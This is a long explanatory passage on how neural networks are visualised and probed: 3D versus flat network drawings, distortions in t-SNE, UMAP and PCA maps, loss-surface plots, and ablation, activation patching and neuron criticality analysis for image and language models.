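The best result for 3D comes from a study of non-neural networks. In *A Study of Mental Maps in Immersive Network Visualization* (Kotlarek, Kwon and colleagues, 2020), 20 people examined drawings of three networks: characters who appear together in *Les Misérables*, scientists who have co-written papers, and the power grid of the western United States. Each person used both a flat drawing on a 30-inch monitor and a 3D drawing in a headset.

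One task was to find the shortest path between two marked points. A shortest path scored 1, a longer one less, and a broken one 0. The average was 0.95 in the headset and 0.81 on the monitor. Almost all of the advantage came from the power grid, the largest network, where the scores were 0.89 and 0.50. Kotlarek and colleagues attribute much of the difference to crossing lines. In the flat drawing of the power grid, lines crossed one another and ran through unrelated points, so it was hard to see which points were connected. The 3D version had few crossings, and users could resolve an overlap by moving their heads.

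People remembered points better with the monitor. They studied five highlighted points for 30 seconds and, after a short break, had to pick them out again. They were slightly more accurate with the flat drawing and took 32 seconds instead of 51. In a third task, spotting points that had been missing from an earlier version of the network, accuracy did not differ significantly. Seventeen of the 20 participants still said they preferred 3D. Because the device and the number of dimensions changed together, the study can't show which one caused these results.

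The advantage in tracing paths probably doesn't carry over to most drawings of neural networks. The power grid has 4,941 points and 6,594 links, which is fewer than three links per point, so finding a route through it is a real problem. The fully connected layers of Harley's digit recogniser average about 446 links per neuron. Each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so there is always a path, and its length is the number of layers it crosses. A user who wants to explain an output needs to know which links carried large numbers for that input. Avoiding crossings could help more in drawings with few links, such as a plan of how whole layers split and rejoin.

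The memory result may be more relevant, because someone exploring thousands of feature maps has to remember where the interesting ones were, and a flat overview could make that easier. But the gap in accuracy was small (0.95 against 0.92, on a scale that gives partial credit for choosing a point near the right one).

*2D, 2.5D, or 3D?* (Feyer, Pinaud and colleagues, 2023) studied drawings that look more like a neural network. The drawings show multilayer networks, in which points are grouped into layers and linked both within and between layers. In biology, for example, one layer might hold genes and another drugs. Participants saw the layers side by side on a flat surface, stacked one behind another like the panels in many neural-network viewers, or spread over the inside of a hemisphere. Everyone wore a headset, so the study compares arrangements, not display devices.

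No arrangement did best overall when 22 people tried six tasks, although the researchers had expected the stacked and hemispherical ones to. With three layers, people misjudged the length of the shortest path in 41% of trials with the flat arrangement and 18% with the stacked one, but that difference could be chance in so small a group. When they had to say which of seven layers was connected to the most others, they were wrong in 18% of trials with the flat arrangement and 45% with the stacked one. That difference could also be chance, but the differences in time and movement on this task were too large for that. People took 139 seconds with the stacked arrangement and 65 with the flat one, and moved 25 metres instead of 5.

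Part of the reason is that people could see the whole flat arrangement from one spot, but had to walk along the stack and remember what they had counted in each layer. Three participants asked for something to write on. Feyer and colleagues used at most seven layers of 30 points, and ResNet50 has far more of both. Comparing distant layers in ResNet50 would probably be at least as tiring, unless the software did the comparing.

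### How well the designers' case holds up

These results support one part of the argument for 3D, that people read a drawing with depth better when they can change their viewpoint. But they can also change it with a mouse, and they have less need to do so with a flat drawing.

The extra space in a headset is less of an advantage than it sounds, because the headset spreads its pixels over a much wider view. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the monitor showed about twice as many pixels per degree of vision as the headset. Newer headsets are sharper, but users may still have to bring fine detail close to read it, and so lose the overview. A large monitor would also provide more room than a laptop. Magana and colleagues acknowledge that the small screen may have put their laptop group at a disadvantage, and they recommend a bigger one for future studies.

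No one yet knows whether the enjoyment lasts. In the Purdue study, just over half of the headset group had never used technology that mixes virtual objects with the real room, so some of their enthusiasm may have been for the headset itself. The researchers suspect that the novelty also distracted learners from the content. If so, practised users might learn more from the headset than these students did, but find it less exciting.

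Inkarbekov and colleagues had little comparative evidence to draw on when they reviewed virtual-reality tools for visualising AI. They started from 940 records and kept 18 papers. One of their aims was to establish the benefits and limits of virtual reality compared with other ways of visualising these systems, but they mostly describe the tools' game engines, kinds of network, scene features and methods of interaction. They report no measurements comparing a headset with a flat screen, and they call for comparative studies.

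The review states that virtual reality "has proven effective in interpreting and understanding complex AI structures". The papers it cites for this mostly present tools. One describes the viewer by Schreiber and Bock, which the review elsewhere calls a prototype that its makers still planned to improve through feedback and evaluation.

### From general lessons to one decision

Two open-ended tasks in the Purdue headset lesson came closer to requiring students to explain why a network gave a particular answer. In one, students drew a 3 near the edge of the writing pad and explained how its position could affect the result. In the other, they wrote a digit they thought the network would fail to recognise and described when such failures are likely.

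Some students gave thoughtful answers. One said that "the weights are designed to recognize numbers in the center". Another drew a 2 with a sloping bottom line and predicted that the network might mistake it for a 3. Others said little more than that the network could not read the digit. Feijoo-Garcia and colleagues found that students who did well on the multiple-choice questions usually gave more detailed explanations.

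Two researchers sorted the students' answers by theme and largely agreed. They judged what the students mentioned and how fully they reasoned, but a detailed explanation can still be wrong about the network. For example, one student suggested that the program "misses some of the pixels" when a digit is close to the side. That would be true if part of the digit ran off the pad, but if the whole digit fitted, the network received all of it and must have failed for some other reason.

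A researcher could check such explanations by moving the same drawing across the pad in small steps and recording when the network's answer changes. To test whether the headset helps people explain decisions, the researcher could ask students on both devices to predict the network's answers to new drawings, and ask another group to do the same without a viewer.

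## What is lost when a network's internal space is drawn as a 3D map?

A map of a network's internal space can show which inputs the network represents similarly, but it loses most of the distances between them and may add groups and gaps that are not in the network. Yang and colleagues used scatterplots of this kind to test how well people judge a network's accuracy.

Software makes such a map by treating a layer's activations as coordinates. In the small network from the first section, inputs of 2 and 1 gave h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so that input becomes the point (1, 0). Inputs of 2 and 3 become the point (0, 4). The distance between the two points is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. A layer with 512 neurons turns each input into a point with 512 coordinates, and the distance formula has 512 squared differences under the square root. A short distance means the layer responded to two inputs in nearly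 the same way.

Nobody can draw a 512-dimensional space, so software makes a projection, which is a drawing of the space's points in two or three dimensions. Most published projections are 2D, and most tests of projections use 2D ones, but the same methods produce the 3D versions.

### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP place the points

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The map uses the first two or three directions and drops the rest. Like a shadow, it can put two distant points on the same spot if they differ only in a direction it dropped.

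PCA at least measures how much variation it leaves out. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into points with 768 coordinates. The first two PCA directions held 6.6% of the variation, and the map drawn from them was a blur.

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, tries to keep neighbours together instead. It first scores how close each point j is to each point i in the original space, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them:

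- p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all points other than i)
- pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points

The scale σᵢ is different for each point. The software sets it so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting known as the perplexity. It then scores closeness on the map, where point i has the position yᵢ:

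- qᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all pairs)

Finally, it moves the points around to make this total as small as it can:

- Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

t-SNE looks for a layout in which each pair of points has the same share of all the closeness on the map as it has in the original space. The total it minimises rises sharply when close neighbours end up far apart, but much less when unrelated points end up together, because pᵢⱼ, a pair's share in the original space, is tiny for unrelated points.

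UMAP works in a similar way (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018, *UMAP*). It links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and gives each link a strength between 0 and 1. A point's link to its nearest neighbour always has strength 1, however far away that neighbour is. UMAP then pulls linked points together on the map and pushes randomly chosen points apart. According to de Bodt and colleagues, the main practical difference from t-SNE is that UMAP pulls harder, which makes clusters tighter.

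On the Wikipedia paragraphs, both methods produced clusters that matched topics such as mathematics and video games. Across four datasets, de Bodt and colleagues found that t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and another distance-preserving method best matched the original distances. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes the same trade-off between separating clusters and preserving overall distances.

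### A thousand points at equal distances

A 3D map cannot reproduce some arrangements of points. Suppose a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and always gives one category a probability of 1. Its output is then a list with a single 1 and 999 zeros, known as a one-hot vector. Any two of the 1,000 possible vectors differ in two places, by 1 in each, so all 499,500 pairs are the same distance apart, √(1² + 1²) = √2.

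A flat map can show at most three points that are all the same distance from one another, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, and a 3D map can show at most four, as the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Each further point needs another dimension, so 1,000 such points need 999 dimensions.

If 1,000 points are all the same distance from one another in the network's internal space, a 3D map must draw some pairs at least nine times as far apart as others. We can show this by centring a ball on each point of the map, with each ball as wide as the smallest gap between any two points, so that none overlap. Together the balls have the same volume as one ball ten times as wide, and any shape with that volume must be at least ten gaps across at its widest. Subtracting half a ball's width at each end leaves at least nine gaps between the two farthest points. On a flat map the ratio is at least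 30, so the third dimension helps a good deal but still leaves a large distortion.

PCA has no good set of three directions to draw here either, because the points vary equally in 999 directions and any three hold only 0.3% of the variation. In t-SNE, pᵢⱼ is the same for every pair of points. The only layout that matches this exactly puts all 1,000 points on one spot, and any other layout makes some categories look closer together than others when they are not.

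Distances between points with many coordinates tend to be similar, though real activations are rarely at exactly equal distances. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) started with 200 points at equal distances from one another and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. t-SNE drew strikingly different maps depending on the changes they chose. They also proved that datasets this close to equal distances can produce every map t-SNE can draw for that number of points.

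Adding the same amount to every squared distance has no effect on t-SNE. Suppose the squared distance is 1 within clusters and 4 between them, so points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same one. Adding 100 changes the squares to 101 and 104, and the distances to 10.05 and 10.20, a difference of only 1.5%. In the formula for p(j|i), the extra 100 multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, which cancels. t-SNE therefore draws the same clusters with the same gaps in both cases.

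The clusters can still be real, because the order of the distances is unchanged and each point keeps the same nearest neighbours. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring a constant amount of distance may help to filter out noise. However, a reader cannot tell from the map whether the clusters are far apart or barely distinct.

A 3D map may not even preserve which points are neighbours. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove that for nearly all possible patterns of neighbours among n points, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and others apart grows with n, so two or three will eventually be too few. The proof covers typical patterns, most of which look random, and a network's activations may be more orderly.

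### Sizes, gaps and shapes

The most direct way to learn what a map distorts is to map data whose structure is known. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) does this with simple artificial data.

| Feature of the map | What the data contained | What t-SNE drew |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | Two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other | Two clusters of about the same size |
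| Gap | Three clusters of 200 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another | Misleading spacing at every perplexity they tried |
| Clump | 500 random points in 100 dimensions | Distinct clumps at perplexity 2 |
| Shape | A tight group in the middle of one spread 50 times as widely | A ring around the tight group at perplexity 50 |

t-SNE distorts cluster sizes because σᵢ adapts to each point's surroundings, which expands dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones. The clumps appeared at a perplexity below the usual range of 5 to 50, and at 30 the same points formed an even cloud. Someone who tries several settings and keeps the most interesting picture could still mistake such clumps for real structure.

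UMAP has similar problems. McInnes and colleagues warn that it can find structure in noise, especially in small samples. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows that repeated runs with identical settings can produce different layouts with different artefacts. In tests on images of handwritten digits and clothing, *EmbedOR* (2025) found that UMAP stretched short distances more than the paper's own method did. For t-SNE, the statistical evidence of such stretching was reliable only on the clothing images.

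A map can also hide unusual points. Bergam and colleagues mapped 5,050 users from a record of financial transactions, 50 of whom were fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. t-SNE gives each point the same total closeness to divide among the others, however remote the point is, so it pulls even remote points towards others. An input that a network handles in a very unusual way may therefore look ordinary on a t-SNE map.

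Adding points in the middle of the data can distort a map more than adding distant ones. Bergam and colleagues took 2,225 BBC news articles, which the language network RoBERTa had turned into points with 1,024 coordinates, and added 220 artificial points designed to be near neighbours of all the others. This halved a standard score for how well the map separated the articles' five topics. Adding 1,100 outliers did not lower the score. Their early experiments suggest that UMAP shares some of these weaknesses, though a single added point disturbs it less.

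### What the maps have revealed

Even so, the maps have helped researchers notice things they might not have looked for. Utrecht University's *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* summarises work by Rauber, Fadel, Falcão and Telea, who projected a network's activations at successive stages of training and joined each input's positions into a trail. On handwritten digits, the trails started out mixed together and separated into ten mostly distinct groups. The trails for the digit 4 separated less well, which suggested that the network needed more training on it.

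In their map of a network trained on photographed digits, most digits unexpectedly formed two clusters, one for bright digits on a dark background and one for dark digits on a bright background. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a useless distinction, and recommended removing brightness differences from the photographs before training. The map shows that the layer kept information about brightness, but not that the network's answers depended on it. Swapping light and dark in a photograph and checking whether the answer changes would test that.

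Maps can also expose mistakes in the data. If a photograph labelled "cat" appears well inside the group of dogs, either the network has misread it or the label is wrong, and a person can check which by looking at the photograph. de Bodt and colleagues list wrong labels and duplicated items among the problems that projections have helped find. They advise using a map only to suggest ideas, then testing those ideas on the original data.

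In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues replaced the dots on such a map with pictures. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, an image network, and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each. They used UMAP to arrange these activations as points on a flat map, then divided the map into a grid. For each square, they averaged the activations and generated an image that would produce something close to that average. The resulting activation atlas has regions that look like fur, water, fruit, text and crowds of people.

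The averaging works only if UMAP has put similar activations in the same square. Otherwise, the average may be unlike any activation the network produced for a real photograph. One layer's atlas also can't be compared with another's, because similar features end up in unrelated places. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (Li and Scheidegger, 2021) presents a tool that aligns the maps of different layers and networks so they can be compared.

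The atlas work gave Carter and colleagues predictions to test. While comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", they noticed an image that resembled both the red stitching of a baseball and a shark's teeth and gums. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to great white shark. They then tried ten patches, each on 1,000 photographs. The patches produced the intended wrong answer about two times in five, or one in two with the most effective corner and size. An arbitrary change should rarely produce one particular answer out of 1,000, although some of the pairs, such as frying pan and wok, are easy to confuse. The researchers also tried patches of random noise as a control, in case the original patches worked simply by covering part of the object.

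The plot behind the baseball discovery differed from an ordinary t-SNE or UMAP map because t-SNE set only the vertical positions. The horizontal axis had a definite meaning. It showed how much more each set of activations contributed to one category than to the other, and the shark-like image stood out because of its position on that axis.

### Loss surfaces

Another popular kind of 3D picture maps a network's weights instead of its activations. It looks like a landscape in which height stands for the loss, the network's average error on its training examples. If θ stands for all the weights together, the loss is L(θ), and a network with a million weights has a loss surface over a million dimensions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, drew slices through such surfaces by plotting

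f(α, β) = L(θ + αδ + βη)

Here θ is the trained network, at the centre of the plot. The directions δ and η are two lists of random changes, with one change for every weight, and α and β set how far to go in each direction. For every point on the plot, the software shifts all the weights to match and measures the loss again.

How wide a valley looks depends on the size of the weight changes relative to the weights themselves. In the small network, multiplying all the first-layer weights by 10 and dividing both output weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input. With inputs 2 and 1, h1 becomes 10, its output weight becomes 0.3, and the output is still 3. But adding 1 to the output weight on h1 raises the output to 4 in the original network and to 13 in the rescaled one, so the rescaled network seems to sit in a much narrower valley.

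Li and colleagues introduced filter normalisation to correct for this. It scales the random changes to each filter, or to each neuron's incoming weights, to match the overall size of the weights they alter. In the rescaled network the output weights are a tenth as large, so the step shrinks from 1 to 0.1 and the output again rises to 4. In their experiments without this correction, changing a training setting that shrinks weights could reverse which of two networks seemed to have the sharper valley. When they applied it, networks in flatter valleys generally made fewer errors on new photographs.

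Li and colleagues' best-known pictures show the effect of skip connections, the routes past a set of filters that ResNet50 also has. They trained networks with 20, 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with and without these routes. The 20-layer networks had smooth valleys either way. The deeper networks had steep, jagged surfaces without skip connections, but with them the 110-layer network's valley was almost the same shape as the 20-layer network's. Li and colleagues inferred that skip connections keep the surface smooth, which helps to explain why very deep networks need them to train at all.

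Removing the skip connections changed both the surface and how well the network trained, but the pictures alone do not show that the jaggedness made training harder. They show the surface around the point where training ended, and a random slice through that point almost certainly misses the point where training began. MacDonald, Valmadre and colleagues (2022), in *On skip connections and normalisation layers in deep optimisation*, later proposed a mechanism by which skip connections speed up training and tested its predictions on residual networks.

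A slice with two directions can also look smooth when the full surface isn't. Suppose a surface over a million dimensions curves upwards equally in 999,000 directions and downwards just as strongly in the other 1,000. A random direction mixes them all, so its curvature will be close to the average, which is 99.8% of what it would be if every direction curved upwards. The plot would show a minimum, although the surface curves downwards in 1,000 directions. Li and colleagues checked for this problem by calculating the strongest upward and downward curvature at each point of their plots. In the smoothest-looking surfaces, the strongest downward curvature was less than 1% of the strongest upward curvature. This rules out steep hidden descents near the slice, but not a large number of gentle ones.

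The opposite mistake is to treat a ridge in the picture as a barrier. The ridge is real, but training may be able to go around it in one of the 999,998 directions the plot leaves out.

A random slice also cannot show the route that training took. In a million dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given path and captures about 0.08% of the path's length. Li and colleagues therefore used PCA to choose directions that follow the path, and found that two of them captured between 40% and 90% of its variation. This is weak evidence for their view that training moves through a space of very few dimensions, because a long random walk in a space of very many dimensions would also have about 76% of its variation in its first two principal directions.

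Even a perfectly accurate plot of the loss surface would not explain an individual decision, because its height shows the average loss over all the training examples. Two networks can have the same average loss and still give different labels to the same photograph.

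## What does changing a running network reveal about its decisions?

Changing part of a running network can show that the part mattered to a particular answer, which a picture of its activations cannot. Suppose the small network from the first section had a third hidden neuron, with an activation of 50 and an output weight of zero. A visualisation tool would draw it as the brightest neuron in the layer, but removing it would not change the output. A reader could see this from the weight, but in a large network a neuron can affect the output through thousands of paths that reinforce or cancel one another. The simplest way to find their combined effect is to change the neuron and run the network again.

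The result is harder to interpret when changing part of the network doesn't affect its output, because that part may be irrelevant or another part may have done the same job.

### Experiments in a web browser

Several free web tools let beginners experiment on a working network, but they differ in what the user can change.

*Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes TensorFlow Playground, a tool that trains a tiny network on simple tasks such as separating two groups of dots. Users choose the number of layers and neurons, the activation function, the noise in the data and the speed of learning, then watch the network train. Removing a neuron and retraining shows what a smaller network can learn, not what that neuron did in the original. The tool also draws each neuron's response to every possible dot position. In one example, several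 neurons in the first hidden layer had each more or less learned the whole task, and many others had little effect on the output.

CNN Explainer runs a network that sorts images into ten categories with about 71% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. Users can upload a photograph and follow its activations through every layer. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) describes a student who uploaded a picture of a pizza topped with bell peppers. The network gave "bell pepper" a probability of 0.71 and "ladybug" 0.2, and the student guessed that a red dot explained the ladybug result. The student could have tested this guess by painting over the dot and uploading the picture again. The 16 students in the study gave the tool average ratings above 6 out of 7 on everything except ease of understanding, but the study had no comparison group and did not test learning.

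Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2 small, and users can type their own text and see the probabilities for the next token. They can also change the temperature, a number by which the software divides the network's final scores before turning them into probabilities. In one illustration, the same scores give the word "visualize" a probability of 73% at a low temperature and 22% at a high one. Changing the temperature therefore shows users how the software picks a word, but not how the network arrived at the scores.

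Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared the tool Transformer Explainer with a popular blog post and a popular video. Ninety beginners each studied one of the three, then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz. Those who used the tool answered 73.3% correctly, significantly more than either other group (p = 0.021 for both comparisons). The video group rated its own understanding about as highly as the tool group did, despite scoring lower.

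Cho and colleagues assigned people to resources at random, but they excluded 38 of the 128, some for failing easy questions about the material they had studied. If the exclusions removed more of the weaker learners from one group than from another, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable. The quiz also came straight after the lesson and covered general ideas, such as why attention has several heads. It had no questions about why GPT-2 ranked one word above another in a given sentence.

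*Are Interactive Visualizations in Machine Learning Education Helping Students?* (Rențea, Migut and Krijthe, 2025) compared interactive and static versions of the same teaching materials. The interactive version improved students' knowledge of PCA but not of gradient descent, the training procedure described in the first section. It made no difference to their motivation for either topic.

Dür, Filzmoser and Rauber built a tool at TU Wien for studying how a network judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The user deletes a word, and the tool shows how much the activations for every other word change in each layer, and any change in the answer. Deleting a noun most affected the words grammatically tied to it, such as a preposition that refers to it. A large change in the activations does not always alter the answer, so users need to look at both.

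### ARRK Engineering's viewer for driving networks

Carmakers have reason to run such experiments because they need to know which failures inside a network could make a car misread the road. ARRK Engineering built a viewer for this purpose. *Convolutional Neural Networks* (Butcher, 2021) describes ARRK as a German company specialising in AI validation tools.

ARRK Engineering's *Blackbox neural network* describes a viewer that takes video or a live webcam feed and draws a network's feature maps as the network classifies each frame. The user can pause the stream to examine one moment, and can strengthen, weaken or remove individual neurons. The user can also mask a region of the picture, add random noise or remove colour filters. After each change, the viewer immediately shows the effect on the classification. It ran at about 5 frames a second while drawing some 10,000 feature maps, 90% of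 the total.

These controls test different things. Suppose the network labels a paused frame "mountain bike". Masking the front wheel tests whether the label depends on that part of the picture, while removing a neuron tests whether it depends on that neuron. Adding noise shows how easily the label changes, but gives little idea why. A user who wants to know whether a neuron detects wheels would have to combine the tests, for example by checking whether masking the wheel lowers the neuron's activation and whether removing the neuron lowers the network's confidence.

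ARRK Engineering states that its method, Neurons' Criticality Analysis, allows reliable statements about how important or harmful individual neurons are. The company reports the viewer's speed, but no success rate for the explanations. Václav Diviš, an engineer at the company, published the method with Marek Hrúz of the University of West Bohemia.

### How Neurons' Criticality Analysis scores a neuron

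*Neural Criticality* (Diviš and Hrúz, 2021) automates the removal experiment. A "neuron" in the paper is usually a whole filter. The software runs the network on a photograph, sets all of one filter's weights to zero, runs the network again and compares the results. It then restores the filter and moves on to the next.

Let y be the probability that the intact network gives to the correct category, y′ the probability after the removal, and z the probability of the wrong category if one has taken the lead. The criticality is:

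- y − y′, if the answer is still correct and the drop is at least τ, a threshold that the user sets
- 0, if the answer is still correct and the drop is smaller than τ
- 1 / (1 − z), if the answer is now wrong and z is below 0.5
- 2, if the answer is now wrong and z is 0.5 or more

When τ is zero, the score can also be negative, which means that removing the filter made the network more confident in the right answer. Diviš and Hrúz call such a filter "anti-critical". The table shows the scores for a photograph of a mountain bike, which the intact network classifies correctly with a probability of 0.90.

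| Filter removed | "Mountain bike" | Leading wrong category | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | none | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1 / (1 − 0.40) = 1.67 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2 |
| D | 0.95 | none | 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05 |

Filter A would score zero if τ were 0.25. Diviš and Hrúz set τ to zero in their experiments and recommend that engineers base its value on a risk assessment in practice.

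Averaging the effect of removing a filter over many photographs can hide the rare, serious mistakes that matter most for safety. An average drop in confidence of 0.02 could mean that removing the filter lowers confidence by two percentage points on every photograph, or that it causes a confident mistake on about one photograph in fifty and has no effect on the rest.

Diviš and Hrúz tested four image networks on 150 photographs of mountain bikes and 150 of street signs that the networks had classified with a confidence above 0.8. VGG16, an older network with a simple chain of layers, had the lowest criticality, and ResNet50V2's was also low. In MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, some filters scored above 1, so removing just one of them could produce a wrong answer. Many of these filters were in early projection layers, which compress many feature maps into a few. One such layer in MobileNetV2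 has only 24 filters, so each may carry a large share of the information.

As a check, Diviš and Hrúz removed the highest-scoring filters one at a time and measured the network's accuracy. In MobileNetV2, accuracy was lowest for the top-ranked filters and returned to about 0.8 around the fiftieth. This shows that the ranking is consistent, but it is a weak test of the method because the score already measures the damage that removing a filter does. When slightly altered photographs had fooled a network, removing the critical filters did not generally restore the right answers, although removing a few of them helped. This result went against Diviš and Hrúz's suspicion that critical filters made such attacks possible.

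In *Neural Criticality Metric for Object Detection Deep Neural Networks*, Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2022) extended the score to networks that also locate objects in a picture. They again found that removing one neuron could significantly improve or worsen the results.

The analysis comes from a method for finding single points of failure in car software, and it suits that purpose because removing a filter directly tests what happens when that filter stops working. But it covers only one kind of fault. A damaged memory chip could give a filter wrong weights instead of zeros, and Diviš and Hrúz did not try other errors because there would be too many combinations. Using the same score to explain what a decision relied on is riskier, because a filter can contribute to an answer without being a single point of failure.

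### When two neurons do the same job

An example network outputs min(1, h1 + h2), the smaller of 1 and the sum of two neurons' activations. On some input, both activations are 1.

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | min(1, 1 + 1) = 1 |
| h1 | min(1, 0 + 1) = 1 |
| h2 | min(1, 1 + 0) = 1 |
| Both | min(1, 0 + 0) = 0 |

Removing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, so both score as unimportant when tested one at a time, although together they produce the entire output. This test can also overstate importance. If the output were ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) and both neurons had a value of 1, removing either would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so each would get full credit for the same result.

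Adding noise instead of removing neurons does not solve the problem. *AX-DBN* (2019), which aims to make networks need fewer resources to run, calls a neuron critical if adding random noise to it makes the network significantly worse, and resilient otherwise. It also says that removing resilient neurons does not affect performance. In the example, moderate noise on h1 or h2 alone leaves the sum above 1 and the output unchanged. Both therefore count as resilient, but removing both would destroy the output.

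Redundancy like this could explain some of the low scores for VGG16. Its layers have between 64 and 512 filters each, enough that some could do similar work. An engineer cannot tell from one-at-a-time scores whether a filter is useless or has a duplicate.

### Replacement values and unfamiliar states

To remove a neuron, the software replaces its value with another number, and the choice of number can change which neuron looks most important. Suppose the output is h1 + 3·h2, where h1 is 10 for every photograph and h2 is 2 for half of them and 0 for the rest. On a photograph where h2 is 2, the output is 16. Replacing h1 with zero lowers the output by 10, while replacing h2 with zero lowers it by 6, so h1 looks more important. If each neuron is instead replaced with its average across all the photographs, removing h1 changes nothing and removing h2 lowers the output by 3, so h2 looks more important.

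| Replacement | Effect of replacing h1 | Effect of replacing h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | −6 |
| The neuron's average | 0 | −3 |

h1 seems more important when values are replaced with zeros, but it has no effect when they are replaced with averages. Both results are correct because they measure different things. The output does depend on h1, but h1 is the same for every photograph, so it cannot explain why the network treated this one differently from the others.

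The network may never produce either replacement value. In this example, h1 is never 0, and h2 is never 1, its average. Later layers were trained only on normal activations, so they may not respond sensibly to other values. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(5 − h1). Since h1 is always 10, that neuron is always inactive. Setting h1 to zero raises the neuron's activation to 5, which may change the output even though the neuron plays no part in any decision the unmodified network makes.

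Masking part of a picture has the same weakness. A black rectangle over a bicycle wheel hides the wheel but also adds four sharp edges, and the network may respond to those. Masking an equally large piece of background helps separate the two effects. A scene simulator can avoid the rectangle by rendering the same scene without the wheel.

### When a later layer compensates

Removing one part of a network can also activate another part that compensates for it. Suppose a later neuron computes b = ReLU(1 − h1), and the output is h1 + b. When h1 is 1, b is 0 and the output is 1. Setting h1 to 0 raises b to 1, so the output is still 1, and h1 looks unimportant even though it produced all of the original output.

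In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

Removing h1 and b together reduces the output to 0, just as removing both neurons did in the redundancy example. But b was inactive during the original decision, so it would be wrong to give it half the credit. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by removing h1 while holding later neurons at their original values. With b fixed at 0, the output falls to 0, which shows that h1 had produced all of it. However, this test creates another artificial state, since the network would never set both h1 and b to 0 by itself.

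### Removing groups and swapping activations

Testing neurons in groups can reveal redundancy, but there are soon too many groups to test. VGG16 has 4,224 convolutional filters, so scoring them one at a time on 150 photographs takes about 634,000 runs of the network. Testing every pair would take about 1.3 billion runs. Even the 24 filters in MobileNetV2's projection layer form nearly 17 million possible groups.

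Researchers therefore have to choose which groups to test. *NeuCEPT* (2022) works backwards from the output, searching each layer for the set of neurons whose activations hold the most information about the set chosen in the next layer. This evaluates neurons together instead of one by one, but researchers still have to intervene on the set to confirm that the network uses it. If h1 and h2 are always equal, the search can also miss one of them, because the other already holds all the information. Removing larger groups also takes the network further from its normal states, and removing a whole layer will usually ruin the answer whatever the layer does.

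Activation patching, another remedy, replaces an activation with its value from a different input. In the small network from the first section, inputs of 2 and 1 gave h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and an output of 3. Inputs of 2 and 3 gave h1 = 0, h2 = 4 and an output of 8. Copying h2 from the second run into the first raises the output from 3 to 3·1 + 2·4 = 11. Copying h1 instead lowers it to 0. The two changes, +8 and −3, add up to the difference of 5 between the runs. Ablating h2 in the first run, by contrast, had no effect.

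The network really produces the copied number, though its combination with the other activations may still be new. Redundancy can also still hide a unit's effect when activations are swapped. If h1 and h2 were both 0 for the second input in the redundancy example, copying in only one of them would leave the output at 1.

The result also depends on which two inputs the researcher compares. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Swapping activations between the two runs can locate the parts that distinguish the buildings. It will miss any part that makes the next word a city, because that part does the same thing in both runs. To find it, the researcher would need a sentence that calls for a different kind of word. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that how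 researchers alter the input and measure the effect can change which parts of a model appear to matter.

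## What can a simulated 3D world reveal about a network's mistakes?

A simulated 3D world can reveal the conditions under which a network makes mistakes, such as a steep camera angle combined with poor light, but not what goes wrong inside the network. These conditions are usually hard to identify from photographs, because two photographs tend to differ in many ways at once. For example, a photograph of a bus in the rain and one of a bus in sunshine may show different buses, at different distances, in front of different buildings. A simulator can render the same bus twice and change only the weather.

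### Changing one thing at a time

The user starts with a 3D model of an object, which is a surface of small triangles with an image stretched over it. The user places the model in a scene with a light and a camera, and the software renders the picture the camera would take. The network labels the picture. The user then changes one number, such as the object's angle, renders the scene again and checks whether the label has changed. The software records what is in each scene, so it can mark thousands of the network's answers as right or wrong without anyone labelling the pictures.

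Suppose the network's label changes from "school bus" to something else when the bus tips forward by 10 degrees. Nothing else in the scene changed, so the tilt must have caused the new label. This is an intervention on the input, like masking a bicycle wheel, but it leaves no black rectangle for the network to respond to. However, changing one number may alter several things in the picture. Tipping the bus hides part of its front, exposes its roof and moves its shadow, and the experiment doesn't show which of these changed the label.

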